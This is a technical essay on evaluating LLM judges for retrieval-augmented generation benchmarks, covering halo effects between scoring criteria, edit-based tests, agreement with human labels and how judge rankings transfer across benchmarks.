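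Human graders' scores on different criteria are also correlated. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former consultants graded 210 attempts by three research agents at 70 tasks. Each attempt was graded by one consultant, who gave it a score from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria. The correlations between criteria ranged from 0.45, for data integrity and format, to 0.74, for data integrity and execution precision. These are about as high as the correlations for ClawTrack's LLM judge, although the tasks and criteria differ.

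Asthana and colleagues conclude that the five criteria probably measure two or three underlying qualities, but they argue that each criterion still matters for deciding which work to accept. To be accepted, an attempt must pass at least 80% of its task's yes/no checks, average at least 2.5 on the five criteria and have no score of 0. Among attempts that passed enough checks, 12 had exactly one criterion below 2. That criterion was execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. Neither analytical rigour nor relevance was ever the only low score.

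The researchers defend those two criteria with their correlations with acceptance, 0.47 and 0.34. This defence is weak because both scores are part of the average that determines acceptance, so they would correlate with it even if they duplicated the other scores. The count of 12 is more useful, though it may overstate how often one criterion decided the outcome. For example, an attempt with one score of 1 and four scores of 2 would still miss the required average if the 1 became a 3.

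A RAG developer can apply the same idea by using human labels to count the answers that fail on only one axis. If just three of 200 answers are wrong but supported, faithfulness and correctness will nearly always lead to the same decision on that benchmark, and three cases are too few to test whether the judge scores the two separately.

### Removing true quality before measuring halo

Good essays tend to have both good grammar and good arguments, so scores for the two should correlate. Educational researchers therefore estimate how good each essay is, then check whether a grader who gives it a higher grammar score than that estimate predicts also gives it a higher argument score than predicted. The differences between actual and predicted scores are called residuals, and the average correlation between them is called residual halo.

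Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it in an audit whose hypotheses and analyses were fixed before the main data collection. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese essays written in preparation for ENEM, Brazil's national school exam. Each judge scored every essay three times on five competencies. The model behind the expected scores is:

log(probability of score k / probability of the next lower score) = essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − repetition effect − threshold for k

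The judges' raw scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 across competencies. Their residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, so much of the raw correlation came from essay quality. Trained human raters of English essays had raw correlations of 0.54 to 0.74, with a residual halo of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another.

By the planned comparison, the judges narrowly exceeded the human average of 0.148 by more than the required 0.10. But they had graded different essays with a different rubric, so Sunkavalli also had the LLM judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters. This reversed the result:

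| English essays | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli treats this check as replacing the planned comparison but considers the question unresolved, partly because the check was added after the first result was known.

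The human figures also rose when the model included the LLM judges, although the human scores had not changed. Across the two sets, the range went from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. The many LLM judges probably dominated the estimate of each essay's quality, so if a human liked an essay more than the LLM judges did, the difference appeared in all that human's residuals. Because residual halo depends on which judges the model includes, a RAG developer cannot reuse the 0.264 figure as a benchmark.

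The statistical model also needs adapting because it assigns each essay a single level of quality, whereas a RAG answer can be fully correct but unsupported. Having people label both correctness and faithfulness avoids this problem. For example, suppose people label 200 answers as both correct and faithful, and a judge wrongly marks ten as incorrect and ten as unfaithful. If the errors were independent, the expected number of answers in both groups would be 0.5. If six answers are in both groups, the correlation between the errors is 0.58.

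Even then, the correlation might have a cause other than the judge's overall impression of the answer. An ambiguous sentence can be hard to grade on both axes. Errors in the human labels can also create a correlation, because if an annotator wrongly accepts an answer on both axes, a correct judge appears wrong twice. Rereading the six shared errors would help distinguish these explanations.

### Comparing the axes across graders

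Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix in 1959. It combines several qualities, or traits, with several methods of measuring them. In RAG, the traits could be correctness and faithfulness, and the methods could be a human and an LLM judge. The correlations in the table are invented.

| | Judge's correctness | Judge's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Human's correctness | 0.75 | 0.62 |
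| Human's faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Agreement between the judge and the human should be higher on the same axis (0.75 and 0.68) than across axes (0.62 and 0.60). This judge passes narrowly. If its own two scores correlate at 0.85 and the human's at only 0.50, however, its scores distinguish the axes much less than the human's do, which suggests a halo effect.

The matrix also shows how well the judge recognises when the two axes differ. With all scores standardised, the correlation between the judge's gap (correctness minus faithfulness) and the human's gap is:

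(0.75 + 0.68 − 0.62 − 0.60) / (2 × √((1 − 0.85) × (1 − 0.50))) = 0.38

This is much lower than either same-axis correlation. The judge can tell good answers from bad ones but is poor at identifying answers that are good on only one axis.

Many studies report only the half of the matrix that shows whether judges agree on the same axis. *RECOM* (2026) had three LLM judges score 10,000 answers to Reddit questions, with a separate call for each axis. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.898 for relevancy and 0.853 for faithfulness. Agreement would be just as high if all three judges gave fluent answers good scores on both axes. Comparing one judge's relevancy scores with another's faithfulness scores would help to test this, and the data needed already exist. Chehbouni and colleagues find that research on LLM judges has focused on whether they agree with other measures and has paid little attention to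 what their scores measure.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied the fuller comparison to simulated personalities. They measured six traits with a questionnaire, multiple-choice scenarios and open answers graded by an LLM. Scores for the same trait agreed across methods more strongly than scores for different traits did in 63% to 75% of tests, depending on the dataset. If the traits were interchangeable, the figure would be about 50%.

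Zhang and colleagues note that the matrix can't separate a persona's real traits from a style shared by everything the model writes. A RAG matrix has a similar weakness if all its graders are LLMs, because they may share the same halo effect. Human grading is the most useful second method, but a program can help on some axes. *Beyond Correctness* compared an LLM judge with a small model trained to detect entailment. The two agreed well on whether a model's searches followed from its reasoning. For short final answers, the entailment model often found no entailment even when the answer clearly followed, so the researchers used string matching instead.

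### Edits that should change one score

Correlations describe only the answers a benchmark contains, but a developer can create the missing cases by editing answers. Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judges could tell when scientific claims went further than their evidence. They made small edits that either strengthened a claim beyond its evidence or changed only its form, such as its register or word order. Three people independently decided whether each edited sentence claimed too much.

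The researchers compared the seven judges at settings where each kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of these edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so after 56.1%. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

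The judges caught 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". Both kinds of edit produce faithfulness errors in RAG. For example, if a passage reports that a treatment may shrink some tumours, an answer can overreach by claiming that it may shrink all tumours, or that it does shrink some. A test that used only wrong names and dates would not show whether a judge catches these errors.

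Even edits meant to be harmless need human checks. The model that generated the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. In 67% of 46 cases, most annotators judged that the padded version claimed more than the original. After an automatic filter removed such phrases, the figure fell to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed too often for the researchers to use padding as a control.

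An older experiment shows that a judge's overall verdict can depend little on correctness, even when the judge has to rate correctness separately. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) edited a chatbot's responses on Arena-Hard Auto and had GPT-4o-mini judge them. Inserting one major factual error in each response lowered the chatbot's overall score by 13%, while rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is uneven because the first edit changed one fact and the second changed the whole text, but an overall score that drops so little after a major factual error is still a poor measure of correctness.

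In RAG, each edit can test several scores at once, because a change that should lower one score should leave the others unchanged. For example, a test might start with the question "In what year did Marie Curie win the chemistry prize?", an answer and a passage that both give 1911, and a reference answer that stays the same throughout.

| Edit | Correctness | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
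| Change the passage to 1903 | Same | Falls | Same |
| Change the answer and the passage to 1903 | Falls | Same | Same |
| Change only the answer to 1903 | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Add a true, supported sentence about her laboratory | Same | Same | Falls |
| Write "The year was 1911" | Same | Same | Same |

Changing only the answer can't show whether a judge scores correctness and faithfulness separately. The expected scores also depend on how the benchmark defines each criterion. Under the definitions in *RAGtifier*, the irrelevant sentence about the laboratory should lower the correctness score from 2 to 1.

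### A two-by-two design

The original and the first three edits in the table cover every combination of a right or wrong answer with a supporting or contradicting passage. A developer can build all four versions for each of 100 questions and compare the average scores. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. Each cell gives correctness, faithfulness and relevance in that order.

| Answer | Passage | Judge that passes | Judge that fails |
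|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Supports it | 0.96 / 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.94 / 0.96 |
| Right | Contradicts it | 0.92 / 0.06 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.40 / 0.84 |
| Wrong | Supports it | 0.08 / 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.44 / 0.60 / 0.76 |
| Wrong | Contradicts it | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.93 | 0.06 / 0.06 / 0.56 |

The two judges' correctness and faithfulness scores are almost identical in the top and bottom rows. A benchmark with only those kinds of answer would hardly separate the judges on these axes, and their correlations would be about equally high. The failing judge's errors appear in the middle rows. It lowers its correctness score when the passage contradicts a right answer, and gives only 0.60 for faithfulness when the answer matches a false passage.

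Averaging over the rows gives the effect of each change. For example, the failing judge's average correctness score is 0.83 for right answers and 0.25 for wrong ones, a difference of 0.58.

| Score | Change | Judge that passes | Judge that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Right instead of wrong answer | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Correctness | Supporting instead of contradicting passage | 0.04 | 0.32 |
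| Faithfulness | Right instead of wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Faithfulness | Supporting instead of contradicting passage | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Relevance | Right instead of wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Relevance | Supporting instead of contradicting passage | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Relevance acts as a control. All four versions give a year in reply to a question about a year, so the relevance score should hardly change. The failing judge's relevance score drops whenever correctness or faithfulness drops, as we would expect if the judge were scoring its overall impression of the answer.

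A judge may also give a wrong but supported answer a low faithfulness score because the passage contradicts what the judge learned in training. For example, the passage may give a year other than 1911 for Curie's chemistry prize. Questions about obscure or fictional facts help to distinguish this effect from halo. If the judge rates answers that repeat false passages as faithful when they concern an unknown chemist but not when they concern Curie, its prior knowledge is the more likely cause.

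The test also needs answers like those the benchmark will grade. A judge might separate the axes perfectly when answers are single years but fail when they are paragraphs, so developers should edit real system outputs and have people check the intended labels. With 100 questions, ten wrong faithfulness verdicts in one row would give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 17% for the error rate, which is precise enough to detect a serious problem but not to compare two good judges. A third condition worth adding is a passage that doesn't mention the year, since real systems often answer from memory when no evidence contradicts the answer.

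### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

A judge can score all axes in one response or each axis in a separate call. *RAGtifier* uses one prompt for both correctness and faithfulness, while *FAIR-RAG* (2025) uses a separate prompt for each criterion. In a single response, the judge generates each score after the previous ones, so an early mistake can influence later scores.

Sunkavalli tested separate calls on 125 of the Portuguese essays with six inexpensive judges. Residual halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Although exploratory, this experiment is the most direct evidence that separate calls help. Some halo remained, perhaps because the judge reads the same well-written essay each time. Random errors in the separate scores could also lower the correlation between them, so separate calls are an improvement only if the judge's agreement with people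 on each axis doesn't fall.

Feuer and colleagues also scored the Arena-Hard Auto criteria one at a time. The scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the chatbots did not. They infer that joint scoring didn't cause the failures they found. The unchanged ranking doesn't show this, because the same chatbot could come first whether or not the judge separates style from correctness.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared scoring each criterion in a separate call with scoring the whole rubric at once, using 5,003 text-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks. Separate calls were the main method, partly to avoid halo. Scoring the whole rubric at once didn't change the paper's main conclusions about whether cheaper classifiers can replace LLM judges and whether the two make the same errors. Those conclusions don't depend on how strongly a judge's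 scores on different criteria correlate, so the result is weak evidence about halo.

Separate calls also let a developer leave the retrieved passages out of the correctness call and the reference answer out of the faithfulness call. A passage that contradicts the reference answer then can't affect the correctness score. Rao and Callison-Burch found that with separate calls, the cost rises proportionally much less than the number of requests.

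The two-by-two design can show whether separate calls for each criterion are worthwhile for a particular judge. For 100 questions and three axes, it takes 400 calls with the whole rubric and 1,200 with separate criteria. If changing the passage shifts the correctness score by 0.32 with the whole rubric but only 0.05 with separate criteria, the extra calls are worthwhile, provided the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones at least as well.

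## RetailBridge, a RAG benchmark that ran all three checks

RetailBridge tests RAG systems on questions a retailer's staff might ask about their own records. Its makers compared several judges, collected a large set of human labels, and tested whether answers were correct separately from whether the evidence supported them. They describe the benchmark in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026).

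The records come from a simulated shop in which language models played sellers and buyers trading 200 real Amazon products. The simulation produced five database tables and three collections of text: sales scripts, reviews and customer inquiries. One question, about the original price of Robert A.'s product with the highest conversion rate, requires two tables. Harder questions require both tables and text.

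Of the 1,680 questions, 591 are answered with free text, 465 with numbers, 329 with names of people or products, 211 with sets of names and 84 with dates. Ten language models answered all of them using the same RAG system, giving 16,800 answers. The judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, decided whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. It was also one of the ten models, and it ranked first with 51.1%, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 50.8%.

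### Human labels and two more judges

Three annotators graded 2,500 answers, ten for each of 250 questions. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.975. Choi and colleagues tested three LLM judges against the majority label. The true negative rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and kappa, which imply that about 43% of the answers were correct.

| Judge | Kappa with human labels | True positive rate | True negative rate |
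|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.960 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 0.959 | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 0.939 | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Qwen3.6-Plus therefore misgraded only about 49 of the 2,500 answers. Correcting for its two error rates would lower the average accuracy of the ten models from 41.0% to about 40.3%. If 95% of the answers were right, the same error rates would give a kappa of only about 0.85.

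The other two judges then regraded all 16,800 answers. Muse's kappa with Qwen3.6-Plus was 0.949, and MiMo's was 0.932. If Qwen and Muse each erred independently on 2% of answers, they would disagree on nearly 4%, and their kappa would be about 0.92. The observed 0.949 corresponds to disagreement on about 2.5%, so the two probably share more than a third of their errors. This estimate is rough because it applies error rates from the labelled sample to the full set.

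Choi and colleagues tested for self-preference by measuring how many more points Qwen3.6-Plus gave its own answers than the other judges did. The difference was +0.7 points compared with Muse and −1.2 compared with MiMo. For all the Qwen models together, it was −0.1 and −0.8, respectively. No difference was significantly above zero, and they conclude that there is no detectable self-preference.

They also point to the change of sign, but the change may only reflect how strict the other judges are. In the labelled sample, Qwen's acceptance rate was about 1.8 points higher than Muse's and 1.5 points lower than MiMo's, whichever model wrote the answers. The test makes a large bias unlikely, but it can't determine which model ranks first, because a lead of 0.3 points is about five questions.

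The questions could also favour some models, since Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models each wrote a third of them. Choi and colleagues found no significant advantage for any family on its own questions. The estimates were +1.0 points for Qwen, −1.1 for DeepSeek and −2.8 for Gemini. When they ran the judge three times, 98.4% of its verdicts were identical and the ranking of the models didn't change.

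### Rules and judge by answer type

Rules that first put answers into a standard form can grade numbers, dates, names and sets. Choi and colleagues compared such rules with the judge on 10,890 answers. The last column is the difference in accuracy multiplied by the number of answers.

| Answer type | Answers | Accuracy by rules | Accuracy by judge | Extra answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
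| Number | 4,650 | 0.412 | 0.417 | about 23 |
| Date | 840 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0 |
| Set | 2,110 | 0.409 | 0.411 | about 4 |
| Name | 3,290 | 0.539 | 0.547 | about 26 |
| All four | 10,890 | 0.468 | 0.473 | about 54 |

Names and numbers account for about nine tenths of this small gap. Shortened product names may explain some of it, since many of the full names are long. However, the comparison covers only totals. The judge could have accepted 100 answers that the rules rejected and rejected 46 that the rules accepted, and the difference would still be 54.

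These rules are more useful for validation than exact match is in open-domain QA, where a rejected answer may still be correct. If a rule treats "$21.31" and "21.31" as the same number but rejects "$23.10", that is good evidence that "$23.10" is wrong. Developers could use such rules to find wrong answers and estimate a judge's true negative rate on numbers without human labels.

Containment, the benchmark's simpler string score, differs far more from the judge. It averages 28.6% across the ten models, 12.4 points below the judge. Free-text answers probably account for most of that gap, because containment rarely matches a reworded sentence. The judge accepted about 1,740 of the 5,910 free-text answers. If containment matched almost none of those accepted answers, free text would account for more than 80% of the gap.

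So rules could grade nearly two thirds of RetailBridge without a judge. The judge matters most for free text, which the rule comparison leaves out. Choi and colleagues don't report kappa separately for free text, but their other figures allow a pessimistic estimate. If free text makes up 35% of the labelled answers and contains all 49 errors, the judge misgraded about 5.6% of it, and kappa is about 0.86, which would still be good agreement.

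### Correct answers and supported answers

For the third check, an independent judge received each answer and the evidence the system had retrieved, but not the reference. It decided whether the evidence supported every claim in the answer.

| | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,057 (42.0%) | 148 (0.9%) |
| Incorrect | 4,145 (24.7%) | 5,450 (32.4%) |

The table includes about 320 more correct answers than the models' average accuracy of 41.0% implies, and Choi and colleagues don't explain the difference. It is too small to affect the overall pattern.

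Only 2% of the correct answers lacked support, so Choi and colleagues conclude that the systems answered from evidence instead of guessing or relying on prior knowledge. This is very plausible, because no model could have learned an invented seller's refund rate in training.

Support was a much less reliable sign of correctness, since 37% of the supported answers were wrong. For example, a system can look up the wrong product and correctly report that product's price. The two verdicts correlate at 0.57, about as strongly as ClawTrack's axes, although thousands of answers passed one test and failed the other.

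Using separate judges with different inputs also prevents one overall impression from determining both scores. But Choi and colleagues didn't compare the support verdicts with human labels, so a judge that accepted any plausible answer could also have produced many of the 4,145 supported but incorrect answers. Only 148 answers were judged correct but unsupported, so the benchmark hardly tests how a judge handles correct answers that a model gives from memory, which are common in open-domain QA.

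### Why people and judge agreed so often

Choi and colleagues attribute the kappa of 0.960 to well-defined reference answers. Other benchmarks with reference answers have lower kappas, so this can't be the whole explanation:

- *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for yes/no verdicts on open-ended answers. Its annotators saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised agreement.
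- In ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared a judge with people on 3,313 list items and found a kappa of 0.793.
- In *Beyond Case Law*, each legal question has an official answer, but the published counts imply a kappa of only about 0.74. Two human raters reached 0.88 with each other.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested the effect of references more directly, on general chatbot tasks. Average agreement between 11 judges rose from 76.6% without a reference to 81.4% with one. References may help more with factual questions, where the verdict depends more on them.

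RetailBridge also had unusually clean questions. Two language models checked them first, then three people reviewed each question, its answer and the evidence. Choi and colleagues kept only the questions that all three approved, which removed many of the ambiguous cases that cause disagreement elsewhere.

The answers were also easy to grade. The systems were instructed to answer with only a name, number, date or short phrase unless the question called for an explanation or description. A system that found nothing useful had to reply "INSUFFICIENT", which any judge can recognise as wrong. Choi and colleagues don't report how often systems gave this reply, but many such replies would raise the true negative rate.

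Finally, because the sellers were invented, the judge had learned nothing about them that could conflict with the references. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested such conflicts by replacing correct references with wrong ones and telling 13 judges to grade against them. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when a random answer of the same type replaced the correct reference. They call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The problem may therefore be small for the strongest current judges, though a developer using a cheaper one should test for it.

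### JAMN Bot and its 43 questions

Results were very different for JAMN Bot, a RAG chatbot that answers university students' questions about postponing exams. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people and GPT-5.4 scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness and correctness.

| | RetailBridge | JAMN Bot, groundedness | JAMN Bot, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
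| Labelled answers | 2,500 from ten models | 39 from one model | 43 from one model |
| Scale | Correct or incorrect | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Human scores | About 43% correct | Average 1.63 | Average 1.24 |
| Alpha among people | 0.975 | 0.894 | 0.687 |
| Exact matches between judge and people | About 98% | 72% | 42% |
| Judge's kappa with people | 0.960 | 0.400 | 0.144 |

The groundedness kappa is low partly because most scores were near the top of the scale, which raises the agreement expected by chance. For the same reason, two people in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a kappa of −0.11 even though they gave identical scores to 78.6% of items.

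The judge matched the human correctness score on only 18 of 43 answers, so high chance agreement can't explain its low kappa of 0.144. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the kappa is roughly −0.1 to 0.4. Even the upper end is below the average kappa of 0.60 between pairs of human raters.

The scale explains part of the problem. The human raters often disagreed about whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2, a choice RetailBridge's annotators never faced. The judge was also more lenient than the raters, giving an average correctness score of 1.44. Farinas and colleagues wrote a reference answer for every question, but they mention giving the judge only the retrieved text, the rubric and three scored examples. If the judge didn't have the references, it had a harder task than RetailBridge's judge.

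A weak judge is a less likely explanation, since GPT-5.4 was nearly the best model at answering RetailBridge's questions. JAMN Bot is also not the only RAG system with low agreement on rating scales. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), which uses intelligence reports, GPT-5.4 gave the same ratings as two of the three annotators 75% to 80% of the time. The rank correlation for overall quality reached only 0.43, about the same as the 0.42 for the best pair of human annotators.

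Farinas and colleagues repeated the scoring with a full-precision version of the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model instead of the compressed one. The judge matched the human correctness score on 30 of 43 answers, and kappa for correctness rose to 0.463. Kappa for groundedness hardly changed, at 0.389. They suggest that agreement on correctness improves as answers get better, but the two versions also ran on different hosts and software.

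The judge's leniency hid much of the difference between the compressed and full-precision models. People gave the compressed model an average correctness score of 1.24 and the full-precision model 1.43. The judge's averages were 1.44 and 1.48, the latter averaged over three runs. A university relying on the judge alone could have concluded that compression did almost no harm.

Farinas and colleagues also repeated the comparison of judges. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B both ranked GPT-5.4 first among seven models, as GPT-5.4 had when it was the judge. GPT-5.4's lead in its own scoring was 0.067 points, less than the variation of about 0.08 between runs, so Farinas and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out self-preference. The same procedure was more informative on RetailBridge, which had 1,680 questions.

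### Long answers and questions without a recorded answer

Another RAG benchmark could repeat every step that Choi and colleagues took, and rules for numbers and dates would make part of the work easy. However, their kappa of 0.960 applies to short answers and may not hold for paragraphs that give the right price but add a false claim about the refund policy.

The support verdicts would need human labels too, because checking several claims against several passages is much harder than checking "$21.31" against one table row.

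When a question has no recorded answer, people must first establish the facts, and they agree less often. When Feng and colleagues had two annotators look up the facts, their kappa was 0.74. A developer should therefore keep the evidence behind each label so that others can check it.

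## Moving a judge to another benchmark or showing it other evidence

A developer who starts a new benchmark might hope to reuse RetailBridge's judge, but can't assume it will reach the same kappa of 0.960 there. Reusing it is reasonable only if judges that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the next, and if the judge will have similar evidence.

### The same 21 judges on three benchmarks

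In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On all three, the judge reads two responses and picks the better one:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot replies with expert labels, which include ties.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs from areas such as mathematics and coding, with labels based on objective correctness.
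- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response.

The researchers used three protocols. One compared each judge with the labels, another repeated the same judgments three to five times, and the third swapped the order of the responses to look for position bias. The table shows six of the judges, with each one's kappa and its rank among the 21.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
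|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15th) | 0.653 (7th) | 0.873 (6th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Its high rank on MT-Bench is weak evidence that it judges better than the others, because all 21 kappas there lie between 0.376 and 0.511. Each has a margin of error of roughly ±0.03, which is as large as the gap between 5th and 15th place. Kappas on JudgeBench range from 0.271 to 0.875, so sampling error doesn't explain Llama's poor result there, even with only 350 pairs.

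The judges' published ranks correlate at 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but at about 0.50 between MT-Bench and either of those two. A choice of judge therefore seems to carry over fairly well between benchmarks that fix the correct choice in advance, but poorly from a benchmark of expert preferences about chat, such as MT-Bench. Even the 0.89 correlation helps little in choosing among strong judges, because the top seven on RewardBench are within 0.03 of each other.

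None of the three benchmarks contains agent runs, retrieved passages or reference answers. JudgeBench is the closest to factual QA, but its judges must work out which response is right, whereas a QA judge can compare an answer with a reference. A judge can be good at one of these tasks and weaker at the other. When Han and colleagues gave 54 judges a reference, the older Llama 3 70B had one of the four highest kappas.

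Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement overstates how well judges perform. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human labels, but its kappa was 0.511. The gap between agreement and kappa was 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain most of it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.77.

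The more likely cause is that the 84.9% excludes every comparison that people labelled a tie. A QA benchmark would produce the same kind of gap if it excluded refusals and partly correct answers from raw agreement but included them in kappa.

Position bias changed between benchmarks as well. Llama 3.3 70B reversed 7.7% of its choices on MT-Bench when the responses swapped places, but 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 reversed 3.8% on MT-Bench and 2.2% on JudgeBench.

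The ranking of the judges may be more stable than the rates. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven judges by how often they were right in both orders of a pair, and the rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.87. However, on 139 difficult pairs, the two judges that were best at noticing a missing qualification were among the three least accurate overall. Seven judges is a small sample, but a faithfulness judge has to notice such omissions, so overall accuracy is a poor reason to choose one.

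Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. A QA developer would probably do better to spend the same effort labelling answers from the new benchmark.

### Where judges come close to human raters

A judge's agreement with people can also vary between criteria on the same answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages.

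They express agreement as an angle. Each rater's scores, minus that rater's average, form a vector with one coordinate per answer. The angle between two raters' vectors is 0° if their scores rise and fall together and 90° if the scores are unrelated. It is the arccosine of the correlation (ignoring its sign), so a correlation of 0.5 gives 60° and one of 0.25 gives about 76°.

To compare judges with people fairly, the researchers averaged two of the three human raters' scores, then measured how far the judges and the third rater were from that average.

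| Criterion | Judges' angle | Third human's angle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 56.4° | 4.3° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 64.4° | 11.0° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 63.8° | 9.3° |

On task quality, which concerns requirements that a rater can verify, the best single judge, at 55.3°, was slightly closer to the average than the third human was. On the other two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues consider subjective, even the best judge was further from the average than the third human was.

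Comparing the judges only with each other would have hidden their disagreement with humans. On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other about as much as humans did, but largely about different things. The average correlation was 0.356 between pairs of judges and 0.357 between pairs of humans, but only 0.207 between a judge and a human.

Comparing judges with one set-aside rater instead of the average of all raters also changes the result. On task quality, a judge's average correlation with one human was 0.418, below the 0.474 between humans. Its correlation with the average of all three humans was 0.519, which would have made the judges look better than people.

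One checkable criterion and two subjective ones are too few to show that checkability causes the gap. Classifying hallucination as subjective is also debatable. These judges apparently had only the question and the answer. A RAG judge can also check claims against the retrieved passages, which could narrow the gap.

### Grading tool calls with and without the correct calls

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a reference helps a judge of agents. The benchmark has 3,808 synthetic business tasks, each requiring two to five calls to software tools. Five models planned the calls from an easy, a medium and a hard wording of each task.

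Six judges scored every plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four axes: choice of tools, arguments, order of calls and coverage of the request. They scored each plan once with the correct calls in the prompt and once without. A program supplied the target scores by comparing each plan with the correct calls. Alignment is 100% minus the average distance between the judge's scores and the program's. The table shows average alignment over plans from the four open-weight models.

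| Judge | With the correct calls | Without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 85.6% | +3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.6% | 85.6% | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.8% | 85.6% | +0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.6% | 84.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 86.4% | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 86.1% | −3.9 |

Giving the judges the correct calls as references helped two of them, hurt two and made little difference to the others. Gemini ranked second without the references and last with them. A developer who picks a judge on a benchmark without references and then adds references could therefore pick the wrong judge.

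The judges' results were similar without the correct calls, perhaps partly because of how the researchers measured alignment. A judge that gives every plan full marks is off by the amount each plan fell short, so its alignment equals the plans' average score. If a model's plans average 80%, such a judge could reach 80% alignment without reading any of them.

The prompt that omitted the correct calls set the default score to 1.0, and most alignments on hard tasks were between 77% and 82%. Verma and colleagues attribute this ceiling mainly to the tasks' difficulty. Changing the default to 0.5 raised alignment by at most one point for the three strongest planning models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest.

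They think the reference hurt Gemini and GPT-5.4 because these judges followed its order of calls too rigidly and marked down equivalent plans. To test this, they gave Gemini the correct calls from a different task. On hard tasks, its alignment was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong reference, compared with 84.6% without one. They interpret this as pure anchoring, but a judge that graded plans against another task's calls would have rejected nearly all of them and scored far lower. It seems likelier that Gemini became stricter because the prompt included a reference, regardless of what the reference contained.

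The target scores are also imperfect. One person checked each of 120 hard tasks, and these human verdicts matched the program's on 92.7% of scores overall but only 82.5% of argument scores, because the program penalises harmless extra arguments. When the judges were measured against the human verdicts, GPT-OSS-120B was the best and QwQ-32B fell to fourth.

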